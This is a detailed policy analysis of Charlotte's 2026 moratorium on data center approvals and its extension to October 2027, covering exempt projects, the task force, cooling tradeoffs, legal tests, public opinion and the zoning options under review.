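| American Tower, Hood Road | Edge | Up to 40,000 | 3 MW | Paused: rezoning not yet approved |

The three exempt projects come to between 712 and 912 MW. The pause stopped 3 MW, less than 0.5% of the total.

The exempt figure may be somewhat low. Axios reported that the exemption covered the first phase of the PowerHouse campus, and the approved rezoning there allows about twice the floor area in the staff's list. A later phase could add to the total if the same approval protects it. The figure may also be somewhat high, because it uses expected capacities and a data center may draw less than its maximum.

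The council could have stopped the Hood Road project without a moratorium by refusing the rezoning. That would have been unusual. Douglas Welton, who chairs the city's zoning committee, told Fahey that he had seen three denials in six years. The pause let council members put off the decision. The city moved the June 15 hearing to some time after November 5, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte delays data center hearing after 150‑day moratorium*, and the October extension presumably delays it again.

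The pause may still have affected large data centers. The staff's list includes only projects that the city already knew about, so it leaves out any developer who was considering a site in Charlotte in June and decided to wait or go elsewhere. A moratorium mostly affects such developers. Before June 8, a developer could have applied to build a hyperscale campus by right in several zoning districts, an option that the pause temporarily removed. Axios counted eight such districts, WSOC-TV nine and Mazuera Arias seven, which suggests that little had been settled about the existing rules. How many megawatts the pause kept out is unknown and could be zero or several hundred.

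Ramsey reported in *Charlotte halts new data center construction, joining growing group in NC* that a man in the audience interrupted the June 8 discussion with questions about an approved project in west Charlotte. The city attorney explained that the pause could not apply to that project. Some council members urged the crowd to take its campaign to the state legislature, which was considering tighter rules for data centers.

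### Other pauses in North Carolina

Charlotte's first pause was short compared with most of the others on the staff's list:

| Length of pause | Local governments |
|---|---|
| 60 days | Durham |
| 90 days | Brevard |
| 150 days | Charlotte |
| 6 months | Kings Mountain |
| About 8 months (April to December 31, 2026) | Wendell |
| 1 year | Apex, Boone, Canton, and Chatham, Gates, Orange, Rowan and Swain counties |

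Gates County was the earliest on the list. Staff dated its pause to June 2025, while Government Technology gave December.

A shorter pause is easier to defend in court, and Charlotte's city attorney had told the council in April to look for the "least restrictive amount of time possible". But most of the other twelve gave themselves at least six months, even though Charlotte probably had the harder job because of its existing definition of data centers.

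Rowan County, northeast of Charlotte, had a similar problem with projects already under way. Its one-year pause did not apply to a data center that a developer had already started, according to The Charlotte Post. The pause also did not stop the county seat, Salisbury, from going ahead with a data center of its own. On June 2, six days before Charlotte's vote, the Salisbury council changed its development ordinance at the request of a developer who planned to build a data center for Flexential, which already owned two in Charlotte.

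## What the city studied during the first pause

In June, city staff told a council committee to expect recommended actions by late summer. When the committee met on August 3, 56 days into the pause, staff had a summary of known impacts, a list of possible rules and a plan for consulting residents, but no recommendations yet. Their first attempt at consultation had failed after one meeting.

### The staff group and the July focus group

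Heather Bolick, the city's chief sustainability officer, led the staff group. The City of Charlotte's June slides show that the group also included the technology and communications departments.

Some of the group's work was administrative. Staff changed the permitting system so that every office applied the pause the same way, wrote criteria for exempting projects, and tracked inquiries and attempted applications. The record of attempted applications could show how much development the pause held back, but the City of Charlotte's August slides don't include a count.

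On July 9, staff brought together a focus group of 19 people to review information about data centers with technical experts and identify gaps. Nine were residents or community leaders. The others included environmental advocates, academics, three people from commercial real estate and a policy executive from the Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group. The developer Robert Combs attended for NAIOP. The list included the head of an electric cooperative but nobody from Duke Energy.

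The city suspended the group a day later, de la Canal (2026) reported in *City of Charlotte suspends data center focus group*. Council members said that staff had started appointing people without asking the council, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Charlotte City Council to reassess conversation around data centers*. They seem to have objected more to who chose the group's members than to the members themselves, since four of them later joined the replacement group.

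### The task force

Staff planned a replacement task force of 20 people, modeled on a community group from SAFE Charlotte, the city's public safety program. Each of the 11 council members would choose one person, and staff would add people from advisory boards and business districts. The City of Charlotte's August 18 announcement, *Data Centers* (2026), names 19 members.

| | Focus group (July 9) | Task force (from August) |
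|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | City staff | Council members chose 11, staff the rest |
| Members named | 19 | 19 |
| Real estate and data center industry | 4 | None listed |
| Business district groups | None | 3 |
| Environmental groups | 2 | 1 |
| Universities | 2 | 1 |

Several members had already taken public positions. Robert Dawkins of Action NC had asked for strict water limits at the May hearing. Toni Mingo, the District 4 member, is probably the Antoinette Mingo who complained about the University City campus. She said in September that data centers "should not be in residential communities at all", according to WSOC-TV's *Committee recommends longer pause on Charlotte data center approvals*. Robert Cox, an energy researcher at UNC Charlotte, and Jeff Robbins, who runs the environmental group Clean AIRE NC, had been on the focus group.

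The industry may have had less influence on the task force than on the focus group, since none of the four industry members from July kept a seat. However, the city lists council appointees only by district, so some of them could work in real estate, and outside experts could attend meetings to answer questions. Rob Nanfelt of REBIC had told Fahey in June that a task force made sense, though he may have expected developers to be on it. Their absence could matter when the group judges whether a proposed standard is practical, since few other people in Charlotte have designed or built a large data center.

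Staff proposed seven meetings between August 14 and September 24, beginning with a 90-minute online session and ending with one to be held only if needed. The City of Charlotte later counted the August 19 session as the first in its *Data Centers Community Task Force Meeting 1* (2026) and the August 27 session as the second in its *Data Centers Community Task Force Meeting 2* (2026), so the earlier online session was either an introduction or did not take place.

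Staff split the data center policy into nine sections and promised a "deep dive" on each with subject matter experts. The sections are not listed in the August slides. Five or six meetings of two and a half hours would have allowed 80 to 100 minutes per section. In that time, members with no background in the subject had to hear a presentation, ask questions and agree on what to recommend.

The city studied water and energy first. Govly's *Data Centers Task Force Meeting* (2026), a brief outside summary of the August 19 session, reports that Charlotte Water explained how it ensures capacity for new users and said it spends about $450 million a year on infrastructure. Officials also discussed cooling data centers with reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater, and the legal barriers to limiting how much water a data center uses. Members of the public worried about which neighborhoods would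 get the data centers.

On September 8 the task force asked the council committee for more time. It had held three meetings by then if it kept to the proposed dates. The 40 days between the suspension of the focus group and the task force's August 19 meeting made up more than a quarter of the pause. Staff could continue their research during that gap, but no community group was reviewing it.

### Public sessions, the survey and the comment map

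Industry representatives, city staff and environmental advocates took part in a town hall on August 20. Dimple Ajmera, the council member who had pushed for the pause, moderated the panels, according to Turner (2026) in *'Data centers are not priorities over citizens'*.

The city then held six feedback sessions in September. The City of Charlotte's *Data Centers* (2026) notice of August 13 lists four in person (at a park pavilion, a city water facility, a site on Central Avenue and a church in University City) and two on Zoom. The times varied enough for people with different working hours to attend at least one. However, the September 10 session overlapped with an online task force meeting planned for that evening, so task force members could not have attended both in full.

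Residents could also answer an online survey from August 17 to September 30 and leave comments on an interactive map until October 4. The survey asked them to rank their concerns and priorities. City of Charlotte's *City Outlines Data Center Engagement Opportunities for Community* (2026) adds that the survey would ask which solutions they might support, while the slides from two days earlier mention the aspects of data centers they support. These questions are quite different, because someone who wants strict noise limits might see nothing good about data centers.

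According to the city's FAQ page, which staff last updated on October 28, the council received the feedback from the six sessions. The page gives no attendance figures or survey results. Results from a survey open to anyone would reflect the views of people who felt strongly enough to answer more than those of Charlotte as a whole.

The survey also ended late, only 36 days before November 5. The city planned to collect feedback, get the task force's recommendations, publish a draft policy and then hold a hearing and a vote. Because state law requires the first notice of a zoning hearing at least ten days ahead, the city had less than four weeks to read the responses and write the rules.

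The June schedule had reserved the second half of the pause for consulting people on proposed changes. The September sessions fell in that half, but the city did not plan to publish a draft until after them, so residents had no text to react to. They could tell staff their concerns, but staff already knew much of what worried them. The August slides had listed residents' concerns about water, electricity, utility bills, heat, noise and pollution near homes, and their requests for earlier notice and clearer standards. The survey's rankings and the map, which sorted comments by council district, could still show which concerns mattered most and where.

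### Saving water or saving electricity

Staff's August summary of environmental impacts contained no estimates for Charlotte. Its most useful point was the trade-off between water and energy in cooling.

The trade-off exists because evaporation removes heat using little electricity. Each gallon of water that evaporates carries away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, and only the pumps and fans need power. A dry system evaporates no water and instead blows outside air across coils filled with warm liquid. This works well on a cool day, but on a hot afternoon the air is too warm to absorb much heat, so the operator has to run refrigeration compressors, which use much more power.

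Staff said one Charlotte campus could use 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer. By a rough calculation, evaporating all of it would remove the heat from about 125 MW of computing. Staff expect each of the city's two hyperscale campuses to draw at least 300 MW, so either the campus will rely on evaporation for less than half of its cooling, or the water figure covers only an early phase.

Dry cooling uses the most extra power when homes and offices are running their air conditioners. Wierman and Ren (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, argue that many American communities lack the water capacity to supply data centers on the hottest days, which can force operators to use dry cooling and put more strain on the grid at summer peaks. By their reasoning, annual water use is a poor guide to a city's problem, because a data center could use a modest amount over a year and still need more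 on a July afternoon than the pipes and treatment plants can deliver.

The city has to supply the water but not the power, so it has a reason to prefer dry cooling even if that shifts the burden to Duke Energy's grid. North Carolina's data centers account for up to 3% of the state's energy demand, and researchers expect that demand to more than double by 2030, according to WFAE (2026). Dry cooling may also save less water than it appears to, because many power plants use water too. In their slides, staff mention this indirect use but don't estimate it.

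Staff also identified cooling systems as a source of continuous noise for neighbors, with occasional noise from generator tests, and warned that waste heat can raise nearby temperatures. Dry cooling systems move a lot of air, so they may be louder unless the operator pays for quieter fans. According to the slides, noise also depends on the site and its surroundings.

NAIOP Charlotte's claim that water is becoming a minor issue is true of some designs. Its guide cites Microsoft campuses designed to use no water for cooling, even in deserts. But it also calls 0.30 liters per kilowatt-hour a leading standard for sites that still evaporate water. At that rate, a 400 MW campus running at full power would use about 760,000 gallons a day.

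Water use varies enormously among the region's existing data centers. Google's campus in Lenoir, northwest of Charlotte, used 327 million gallons in 2024, WSOC-TV reported, about 80 times as much as Meta's Forest City site that year. Google's campus may be larger, so cooling design probably explains only part of the difference. Google publishes its figure, but utilities serving the region's largest data centers declined to give details, and North Carolina's public records law does not cover water use. That makes it hard for Charlotte to check a developer's forecast against what similar buildings nearby use.

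### The World Resources Institute report

The main outside study during the first pause came from the World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organization based in Washington. According to the city's FAQ page, the report outlines the known impacts of data centers and what local governments across the country are doing about them. It also includes "some assessment of environmental impacts specific to Charlotte", but no direct recommendations for the city's policies and regulations.

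Staff had promised more in June, when their slides said that an environmental consultant would "conduct independent research and make recommendations in collaboration with the City" during the 150 days. WRI provided the research, and the city now plans to hire a consultant during the extension to work on "detailed mitigation requirements and policy language".

The city most needs detailed requirements. A report can establish that cooling equipment is noisy, but a zoning code needs a decibel limit, a place to measure the noise and a measurement method that a developer can't easily dispute. The city seems to have little in-house technical expertise. In August, staff noted that if the city required water, energy or noise plans with an application, it would probably have to pay outside specialists to review them.

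The missing recommendations could also cause legal trouble. Staff listed the consultant's work among the actions that the law required the June ordinance to describe. If the ordinance included it, a developer challenging the extension could argue that the city had not taken every reasonable and feasible step it proposed. The city could plausibly answer that WRI was the consultant and that staff were supposed to turn its research into recommendations. But under the June wording, the consultant was to make the recommendations, and finding a consultant within five months seems possible.

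The city also had little time to use WRI's work. On September 28, with 38 days left in the pause, the city said it needed more time to review the research, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council eyes data center moratorium extension* (2026). Staff still had to study tools such as cooling standards and "capacity verification", which presumably means checking that water and power supplies can support a project.

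Policies from other places may be hard to copy. In its national overview, the World Resources Institute notes that hyperscale development is concentrated in a few regions, and that Virginia has the most data centers, followed by Texas and California. Local governments there operate under different state laws. A county in another state might be able to stop allowing data centers by right, but Charlotte would probably need every affected landowner's consent to do so. For each policy in the report, the city has to determine whether North Carolina law allows it before considering whether it is effective.

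### NAIOP Charlotte's case for data centers

The city describes WRI's local assessment as environmental, which leaves open what Charlotte would gain from data centers. NAIOP Charlotte tried to answer that question in the guide that REBIC hosts on its website. It dated the guide May 2026 and revised it on June 15, a week after the council adopted the pause.

NAIOP's members have a large stake in data centers, which by the association's count made up 43.3% of private office construction in the United States in the year to July 2025, up from 19.7% two years earlier. Much of the guide comes from a four-person panel in April: Combs; a construction executive; Catawba County's economic development leader; and Collin Brown, the lawyer for American Tower's paused project on Hood Road.

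Its strongest argument is about tax revenue. If Combs is right that a data center would be worth at least $1.35 billion more than a warehouse on the same site, the difference would bring in $1.35 million a year for every ten cents of tax per $100 of value. The estimate is a developer's forecast for one parcel, but the Central Pines Regional Council (2026) also describes very large gains elsewhere, including data centers in rural Nebraska that pay more than 100 times the property tax the same land produced as farmland. The council cautions that the long-term value depends on how officials assess the equipment. Servers lose value quickly, so the tax base could shrink between upgrades even if the building stays full.

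NAIOP's main local example is Maiden, where Apple has invested more than $6 billion over 15 years. The town's tax rate fell from 40 cents to 38 cents per $100 of property value while it built a town hall and police and fire buildings. (The guide gives the rate per dollar, which would be a 40% annual tax and must be an error.) UNC Media Hub's *North Carolina's data center boom is reshaping the state's energy environment* confirms the new town hall, a fire station and the lower rate. The rate cut saves the owner of a $300,000 house $60 a year, so the new buildings are probably the larger benefit. One campus can transform the budget of a small town like Maiden, but it would matter much less in Charlotte, which has more than 900,000 people.

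The other tax example, Loudoun County in Virginia, had a $200 million surplus because data centers opened faster than it had forecast. This suggests that data center revenue is hard to predict, and a city that budgeted for rapid growth could end up with a shortfall.

The evidence on jobs is weaker. Apple employs about 400 people in Maiden. That is twice the 200 direct and support jobs it first promised, but only one job for every $15 million invested. NAIOP also cites a 2024 study by Virginia's legislative auditors, who credited data centers with 74,000 jobs in the state. Most were construction jobs, which last only as long as companies keep building.

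The most misleading figures are prominent in NAIOP's two-page summary for public officials, which REBIC also hosts. The summary reports that 48 North Carolina projects moved forward through Duke Energy in 2025, with $24 billion in investment and 40,000 jobs. The full guide explains that these projects came from "prospective large-load users", which can include factories. The total averages more than 800 jobs per project, while the city's presentation put a typical data center at 20 to 50 employees. Most of the 40,000 jobs must therefore be in construction or at other kinds of business.

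The summary also calls local spikes in power bills a myth. NAIOP is right that Duke spreads generation costs across its customers, so living next to a data center does not by itself raise a household's rates. But the summary leaves out the full guide's caveat that overall generation costs may rise as the grid expands, in which case people near the data center would pay more along with everyone else.

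NAIOP's advice to treat data centers differently by size is more useful to the city, but its two documents give different thresholds. NAIOP sets the threshold at 20 MW in its guide, but in its summary for officials it says colocation projects, which can reach 100 MW, do not warrant the same review as hyperscale campuses. Either threshold would separate Charlotte's two hyperscale campuses from its two smaller projects. A 60 MW colocation building would get the stricter review under the guide but not under the summary, and the city has no such project on its June list to help it decide.

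## Why the council extended the pause to October 2027

By early September the city had two months left and no draft rules. Staff had planned for this possibility. In the timeline they showed a council committee on August 3, the council would end the pause by either voting on proposed ordinance changes or extending the moratorium (City of Charlotte, 2026). The task force that was supposed to help write those changes had not yet met.

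### From nine months to eleven

| Date (2026) | Day of the pause | Step |
|---|---|---|
| September 8 | 92 | Council committee backs an extension of up to nine months |
| September 14 | 98 | Staff update the full council |
| September 28 | 112 | Council votes to hold a public hearing |
| October 12 | 126 | Hearing on an extension of up to 11 months |
| October 26 | 140 | Council votes unanimously to extend the pause |

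Reporters differed on who asked for more time. According to WFAE's *Charlotte could extend data center moratorium by nine months*, city staff made the request, and Deputy City Manager Alyson Craig said they might ask the full council for another nine months. WSOC-TV attributed the request to the task force. Both may be right, since staff organized the task force and presented the update to the committee that day. But the task force had met at most three times, so it was better able to say that it had barely started than to estimate how long the work would take.

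WFAE expected the full council to vote on the extension on September 14, but the City of Charlotte lists only a staff update for that date, as part of the city manager's report. The council could not have lawfully extended the pause that night, because state law requires a hearing first, with newspaper notice at least ten days ahead, and the committee had met only six days earlier.

The September 28 vote set the hearing for two weeks later, so the first notice had to appear by October 2. On the day of the hearing, the council expected a final vote by the end of the month, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council to hold hearing on data center pause* (2026). It voted with ten days to spare, so a two-week delay would have let the pause expire.

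The council scheduled the hearing on September 28, before the city had finished consulting residents. Staff led another feedback session the next day, and the online survey stayed open until September 30.

The extension adds 347 days to the original 150, for a total of 497. That is longer than any of the 12 other pauses on the staff's June list, which were all for a year or less. The committee's figure of nine months would have ended the extension on August 5, 2027, and the council added 74 days to that.

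Neither the city's timeline nor the local news coverage explains the change, which happened between the committee meeting and the October 12 hearing. By the hearing, the proposal was for up to 11 months, according to *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents* (Turner, 2026). One possible reason is the state legislature's calendar. In odd-numbered years the General Assembly convenes in January and usually works into the summer, sometimes later, so an August deadline could have come before it settled the questions that council members raised in October. The council may also have wanted the pause to end on a Monday, the day on which it has held all its data center votes. October 18, 2027 is a Monday, while August 5 is a Thursday.

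Charlotte did not publicly explain why the work would take 74 days longer. That could matter in court because a pause can legally last only as long as the city needs. A developer could ask what the city learned in September that required the extra time, and the city's answer would be stronger if it had explained this publicly at the time. ECO TIP West made a similar complaint about the length of Chatham County's pause.

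### The reasons officials gave

In September, officials mostly talked about work they had not finished. By the night of the final vote, council members were also talking about decisions they wanted from the state. Sorting the reasons by who has to act shows how much of the work the city can complete on its own:

| Reason | When officials gave it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Gather more input from residents | September 8 | City |
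| Study other local governments' policies | September 8 | City |
| Work out noise limits | September 8 | City |
| Work on air pollution monitoring | September 8 | City, with county and state air regulators |
| Coordinate with state agencies | September 8 | City and the agencies |
| Review the WRI research | September 28 | City |
| Study cooling standards | September 28 | City, within the state building code |
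| Study ways to verify capacity | September 28 | City for water, Duke Energy for power |
| Write detailed requirements and policy language | October | City and a consultant |
| See what the state will do about data centers and local zoning powers | October 26 | General Assembly |

Noise is the clearest reason for more time. The city can already set noise limits, but a poorly chosen limit would either fail to protect neighbors or rule out equipment that could run without disturbing them.

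More research on air pollution may achieve less. Monitors near a data center could show how much its backup generators add to local pollution, but the county issues the air permits, and the city cannot tighten the underlying standards by itself. This is probably why the task force wanted time to coordinate with the state Department of Environmental Quality, as WSOC-TV reported.

It is less clear why staff still needed to research cooling standards as of September 28, as WSOC-TV reported, since the state building code prevents the city from requiring a particular cooling system. Staff may have been considering a limit on a site's water use, which would leave the choice of equipment to the developer, or conditions attached to a rezoning. A rule about the equipment itself would first require the state to change its code.

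Some of these tasks also repeat research the city had planned to finish by August 22. On October 23, three days before the final vote, WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council to vote on extending data center moratorium* (2026) described the staff's purpose as further research on the impact of data centers and on possible regulations, which is almost the same as their June assignment.

### Why the task force wanted all the rules at once

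Task force members opposed an option for the city to adopt a noise limit in the fall and keep working on everything else. They told the committee that all the changes should take effect together because adopting rules one at a time could lead to further moratoriums and leave businesses unsure what to expect, according to WSOC-TV.

There is a good legal reason to agree with them. The June pause was to end early if the council adopted specific standards for data centers, so passing a noise rule alone might have reopened applications before the city had any rules on water or location. Developers who filed then could have used permit choice to avoid later rules. The council could have fixed this by rewriting the end date when it extended the pause, but that still would have required an extension.

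A company planning a site would also find one set of rules easier to deal with than new ones every few months. Council member Dimple Ajmera made a similar point at the committee meeting, saying Charlotte "should establish clear rules for our residents and our businesses to follow."

A drawback of adopting the rules together is that the easier ones have to wait for the harder ones. This matters most to people who live near the University City and Moores Chapel campuses, where construction continues during the pause. New zoning standards probably would not apply to those projects, but a change to the city's general noise limits might. If the council delays that change until October 2027, neighbors could wait another year for protection that doesn't depend on the other rules.

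### Waiting for the General Assembly

Council members mentioned the state legislature several times on October 26, and WSOC-TV reported that they were mainly waiting for the state to act. They wanted to know whether legislators would change local governments' powers over data centers, regulate the industry directly, or pass a proposed two-year statewide moratorium that had bipartisan support.

JD Mazuera Arias, whose district includes Hood Road, hoped the city would "see some of our authorities be reinstated to us" over how it plans and develops land. He was presumably referring to the 2024 down-zoning law. If legislators repealed it, the council could consider ending by-right approval for large data centers without asking every affected owner for consent.

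Waiting makes sense for rules of that kind. Otherwise, the city might spend months designing a size limit to fit current law, and legislators could then make it unnecessary. A statewide moratorium would also make the rules much less urgent, because developers could not file in Charlotte regardless of what the council did. If the state set its own standards, the city might have to rewrite any local standards that conflicted.

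But the legislature may do nothing. A new General Assembly convenes in January 2027, and any bills the current one has not passed will lapse and must be reintroduced. The council has no control over that schedule. If some of the rules depend on the state, and the task force is right that all of them should be adopted together, the city has no obvious point at which to stop waiting. The October 2027 deadline will lead to a decision only if the council is willing to adopt the rules it can under existing law.

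Several of the standards don't need a change in state law. The city can already set noise limits and charge large water users for the upgrades they require.

Ed Driggs said on October 26 that the council had the length of the moratorium "to do what we think is necessary". He had voted against even holding a hearing in April because the council knew too little. His comment fits the wording of the extension, which ends "no later than" October 18, 2027, so it could end sooner.

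### Whether these reasons meet the legal test

A city can extend a moratorium only if it has taken every reasonable and feasible step it proposed in the original ordinance and identifies new facts or conditions. The extension ordinance must state the city's reasons, and a court would start with that text and give less weight to what officials told reporters. The reasons officials gave publicly still give some idea of how strong the city's position is.

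The city has a fair record on the first requirement. It formed the staff group, obtained a report on the effects of data centers and on other governments' rules, held six feedback sessions and ran a survey. It did not propose any rules, but its description of the second half of the pause refers to "any necessary" code amendments, which would go through the council "if warranted". If the June ordinance was similarly conditional, the city could argue that it never promised to have rules ready by November 5.

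A challenger's two better arguments would be the environmental consultant's missing recommendations and the avoidable 40-day delay when the city had to replace its focus group. But a court might not hold the delay against the city, because the statutory test is whether it took the steps it proposed, however inefficiently.

The second requirement is probably harder to meet. Running out of time is a weak reason because the council chose the original deadline, and the mayor had warned in April that staff might need six months just to make recommendations. The down-zoning law was not new either, since Axios had reported in May, four weeks before the first vote, that it might force staff to "get creative" with their policies.

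The WRI report is probably the best of the developments the city could cite, since it assesses some environmental impacts in Charlotte specifically and the city did not have those findings when it adopted the pause. To use the report well, the extension ordinance would need to connect a particular finding to a standard the city still has to write. Citing the report without that connection would be weaker, especially since the city describes the report's subject on its website as the "known impacts" of data centers.

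The court ruling against Chatham County also came after June. It gave Charlotte a reason to check its own rules more carefully, though the ruling may have depended on one developer's specific permits and spending.

A state bill introduced after June 8 could also count as a new condition, but it would be hard to use it to justify the length of the pause. The city can estimate how long it needs to write a noise standard, but not when legislators will restore its powers, or whether they ever will. A judge could reasonably doubt that a pause is no longer than necessary if its main purpose is to wait for the legislature.

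The extension looks defensible if the ordinance relies on the unfinished technical work, and more vulnerable if it relies on the legislature. Council members' emphasis on the state on October 26 did not help the city's case. They were probably being candid about what mattered to them politically, but a developer's lawyer could quote them as evidence that the city was waiting for the state instead of working.

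Kimberly Owens told her colleagues that they had no other option, Turner reported. She supported the extension even though she had worried in April about the message a moratorium would send. The council had ten days left and no draft, so she was mostly right that it could not let the pause expire. By-right applications would have reopened on November 5, and even a short gap would have let developers lock in the old rules.

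The council could have approved the nine months the committee had recommended, or allowed small edge sites to proceed while it worked on standards for larger ones. A shorter extension would have kept more pressure on staff, but it would also have made a second extension more likely, and the city would have had to find new facts to justify that one. The case for covering small sites is weaker, since the concerns officials raised about water and power apply mainly to big campuses.

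### Neighbors and electricians

In May, many of the people who spoke against a pause came from the real estate industry. At the October 12 hearing, according to Turner, the council heard from workers who wanted the pause lifted and residents who wanted it extended. Council members may find opposition from people whose wages are at stake harder to dismiss than opposition from developers.

Ulysses Agard lives in the Creekside Grove neighborhood, a few steps from American Tower's property on Hood Road. He told WSOC-TV (*City Council plans to vote on whether to extend data center pause*, 2026) that he had moved there for the peace and quiet, and that it made no sense to put a data center so close. He worried about noise and demand on utilities, and he wanted a longer pause.

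American Tower told the station in April that its heating and cooling equipment would be about as loud as an office building's. This is plausible for a 3 MW site, but office equipment usually runs less at night, while a data center needs cooling around the clock. Neighbors are most likely to notice the difference when they are trying to sleep. Agard also can't tell from the comparison how many decibels would reach his house.

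The council could protect him without a citywide pause, because the Hood Road project needs a rezoning, which the council can refuse or approve with conditions. The best argument for making the project wait is that the council would otherwise negotiate those conditions before deciding how much noise is acceptable near homes. Council member LaWana Mayfield asked a related question on October 26: "what is that distance from residential and proposed residential?" Nobody could answer because the city had not set one.

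That uncertainty has left American Tower waiting for a decision on one of the smallest types of data center. The company applied in the fall of 2025 and will have waited about two years if the pause runs its full length.

Jessica Wilson, a union electrician, told WSOC-TV that steady work building data centers had let her buy a house and pay off much of her debt. These assignments typically last 18 to 24 months, she said, which is unusually long in a trade where people often move between short jobs. Some council members said labor unions had told them the moratorium was keeping union members from getting new work, according to WSOC-TV.

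The unions' complaint is stronger for 2028 than for the next few months. Construction can continue on the three exempt projects, which total at least 712 MW, and a large campus needs electricians for years. Developers normally get permits for their next project while building the current one, but under the pause nobody can apply until October 2027. Even a developer who applied as soon as the pause ended would need time for approvals and site work before electricians could start inside the building. The total pause of 16 months could therefore leave electricians with a gap in work after the exempt projects end, about as long as one of Wilson's assignments.

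Electricians can look for work elsewhere in the region, but several North Carolina counties have their own pauses, and a job in another county may mean a long commute. The number of projects Charlotte would have attracted without the pause is also uncertain. The unions' claim that their members lost work is reasonable, but they have not estimated how much.

Wilson told the station that she shared some of the residents' concerns and did not want her work to harm her family or her community. Her position is compatible with an extension that produces good rules and ends in time for her next job.

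At the October meeting, Danté Anderson called data centers "an economic opportunity that we're seeing expand throughout the country". Most of the work they offer is in construction, since data centers need few permanent employees. Other council members also said they wanted Charlotte to benefit from data centers and hoped the extension would clarify the rules.

Anderson still voted to extend the pause, as did every other council member. A member who wants more data centers could support a delay because companies are more willing to invest where the rules are settled and likely to survive a lawsuit. One who wants far fewer could support it because it blocks new applications in the meantime. The unanimous vote showed that members agreed they needed more time, but they may well disagree about how to use it, and the extension let them postpone that debate.

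### A poll with two nearly equal sides

Hearings mostly attract people with strong opinions. A poll that SurveyUSA conducted in October for WSOC and WRAL, a Raleigh television station, gives a better idea of what the wider public thinks, although it covered adults across North Carolina and not just Charlotte. WSOC-TV reported the results in two groups:

- 43% supported encouraging data centers, or permitting them on the condition that companies cover all of their energy, water and infrastructure costs.
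- 42% wanted a temporary pause, or were against any further building.

The remaining 15% presumably had no opinion or gave another answer. A one-point difference is too small to show that either side is ahead.

The grouping may also make the public look more neatly divided than it is. Encouraging data centers is quite different from accepting them only if they cover their full costs, and a temporary pause is much milder than opposition to all further development. The two middle positions could be close, because someone who wants data centers to cover their full costs might support a pause while officials work out how to make them do so, which is roughly what Charlotte says it is doing.

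Council members who want the jobs can use the poll to point out that the strong support for a pause at the May hearing did not reflect opinion across the state. Those who want strict rules can reply that some of the 43% attached a demanding condition, which the city cannot meet by itself because it does not control electricity rates.

### The plan for the next year

Charlotte described its plans for the extension on its website, which staff updated two days after the vote. Starting October 27, staff will work with additional experts on the "tools needed to ensure responsible data center development". The task force will review the research, meet policy experts and consolidate its recommendations. A consultant will help with the policy language and with detailed requirements for reducing the effects of data centers. The city will also coordinate with regulators that have powers it lacks, and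 it promised residents more opportunities to comment.

This list is more practical than June's. The first pause was mainly for learning how data centers affect a city, while the second is supposed to produce wording the council can adopt. The consultant is probably the most important addition, because neither WRI nor the task force could write technical standards.

The city still has to complete all the steps it had planned to finish before November 5, from the task force's recommendations to a hearing on a draft policy. The website gives no deadline for any of them except the end of the pause. The city said it would publish a timeline for public engagement once it had finalized a new plan.

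The council's usual pace gives a rough idea of when the draft has to be ready. In the ordinary rezoning case from the spring, the council decided four weeks after the hearing. At that pace, a vote on October 18, 2027 would need a hearing by September 20 and a first newspaper notice by September 10. To give residents a month to read the draft before the first notice, which they did not get in 2026, staff would have to publish it by about August 10. That leaves a little over nine months from the October 2026 vote to hire the consultant, finish the research and write the rules. This is close to the nine months Craig mentioned in September 2026, though perhaps by coincidence. The remaining time would go to public review and the council's own procedures.

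Nine months should be enough if the city starts promptly. Chatham County adopted its pause in February 2026 and had held a hearing on how to handle data centers by the end of November, although a county with less urban land may have an easier task. Charlotte also begins with research and public comments it did not have in June.

As of early December 2026, the city does not appear to have announced a consultant, a draft or a new schedule. Five or six weeks without an announcement after a vote is not unusual, particularly if staff are choosing a contractor. But the city lost a similar amount of time in the summer, when it had to replace its focus group, and never made it up. If the draft is late again, the council will have to choose in the fall of 2027 between letting the pause expire and seeking a second extension, which would require another hearing and new facts.

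## The zoning, noise and site rules under consideration

On August 3, Charlotte staff gave a council committee the fullest public account of the rules the city might write. Their slides sorted possible rules into those the city already applies, could adopt, needs to study further or has no power to adopt. Only the first column below describes rules in force.

| Subject | Already does | Can do | Still evaluating | Cannot do |
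|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Sets rules for setbacks, height, landscaping, screening, tree preservation and protected watersheds; works with developers and neighbors on rezonings | Require informational meetings or notices | Redefine data centers and add requirements for high-intensity sites | Remove data centers, as now defined, from districts that allow them |
| Noise | Issues violations above set limits; restricts sound further near schools, houses of worship and medical facilities | Update the noise ordinance; require a noise mitigation plan with an application | The wording of any changes, including for low-frequency hum | Eliminate noise completely |
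| Lighting | Limits brightness; requires screening or shielding against glare | Require a lighting study with an application | Stricter limits on upward light, light trespass and color temperature | Eliminate exterior lighting |
| Decommissioning | Nothing listed | Require a plan with an application | Nothing listed | Nothing listed |

Nearly everything in the "can do" column would require developers to provide information, such as by holding a meeting or submitting a plan, but would let them build the same data center. The exception is the noise ordinance, because a new limit could force a quieter design. Staff were still evaluating the options most likely to change what gets built.

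By late October the city had not drafted rules from the list, and staff may have changed their minds about individual options since August.

### Separating large data centers from small ones

The UDO treats data centers of every size as one use. Staff are considering defining high-intensity sites separately and adding requirements for them. The task force discussed the same idea at an introductory online session on August 14, according to Govly's *Data Centers Task Force Meeting #1* (2026).

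The city would need a threshold for what counts as a large data center. Savannah, Georgia, chose 10 MW for a proposed moratorium, which had a hearing in August (City of Savannah, *Public Hearing on Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium*, 2026). NAIOP Charlotte has suggested 20 MW. A 12 MW colocation building like the one going up in Uptown would count as large under Savannah's threshold but not under NAIOP's. Savannah's proposal also covers the conversion of warehouses of 200,000 square feet or more, which a rule written only for new construction could miss.

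Power is a better measure of intensity than floor area, but it is harder for a zoning office to check. An operator can double a building's power demand without enlarging it by replacing old servers with denser ones. A developer could also divide a 40 MW campus into several buildings that each fall below the threshold. The definition would therefore have to cover the whole site and probably use the capacity of its grid connection, which Duke Energy already has to know.

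Staff ruled out removing data centers from zoning districts because of the 2024 down-zoning law, and they gave the same warning about this option. A new definition might need owners' consent, depending on how it affects land where data centers are already allowed.

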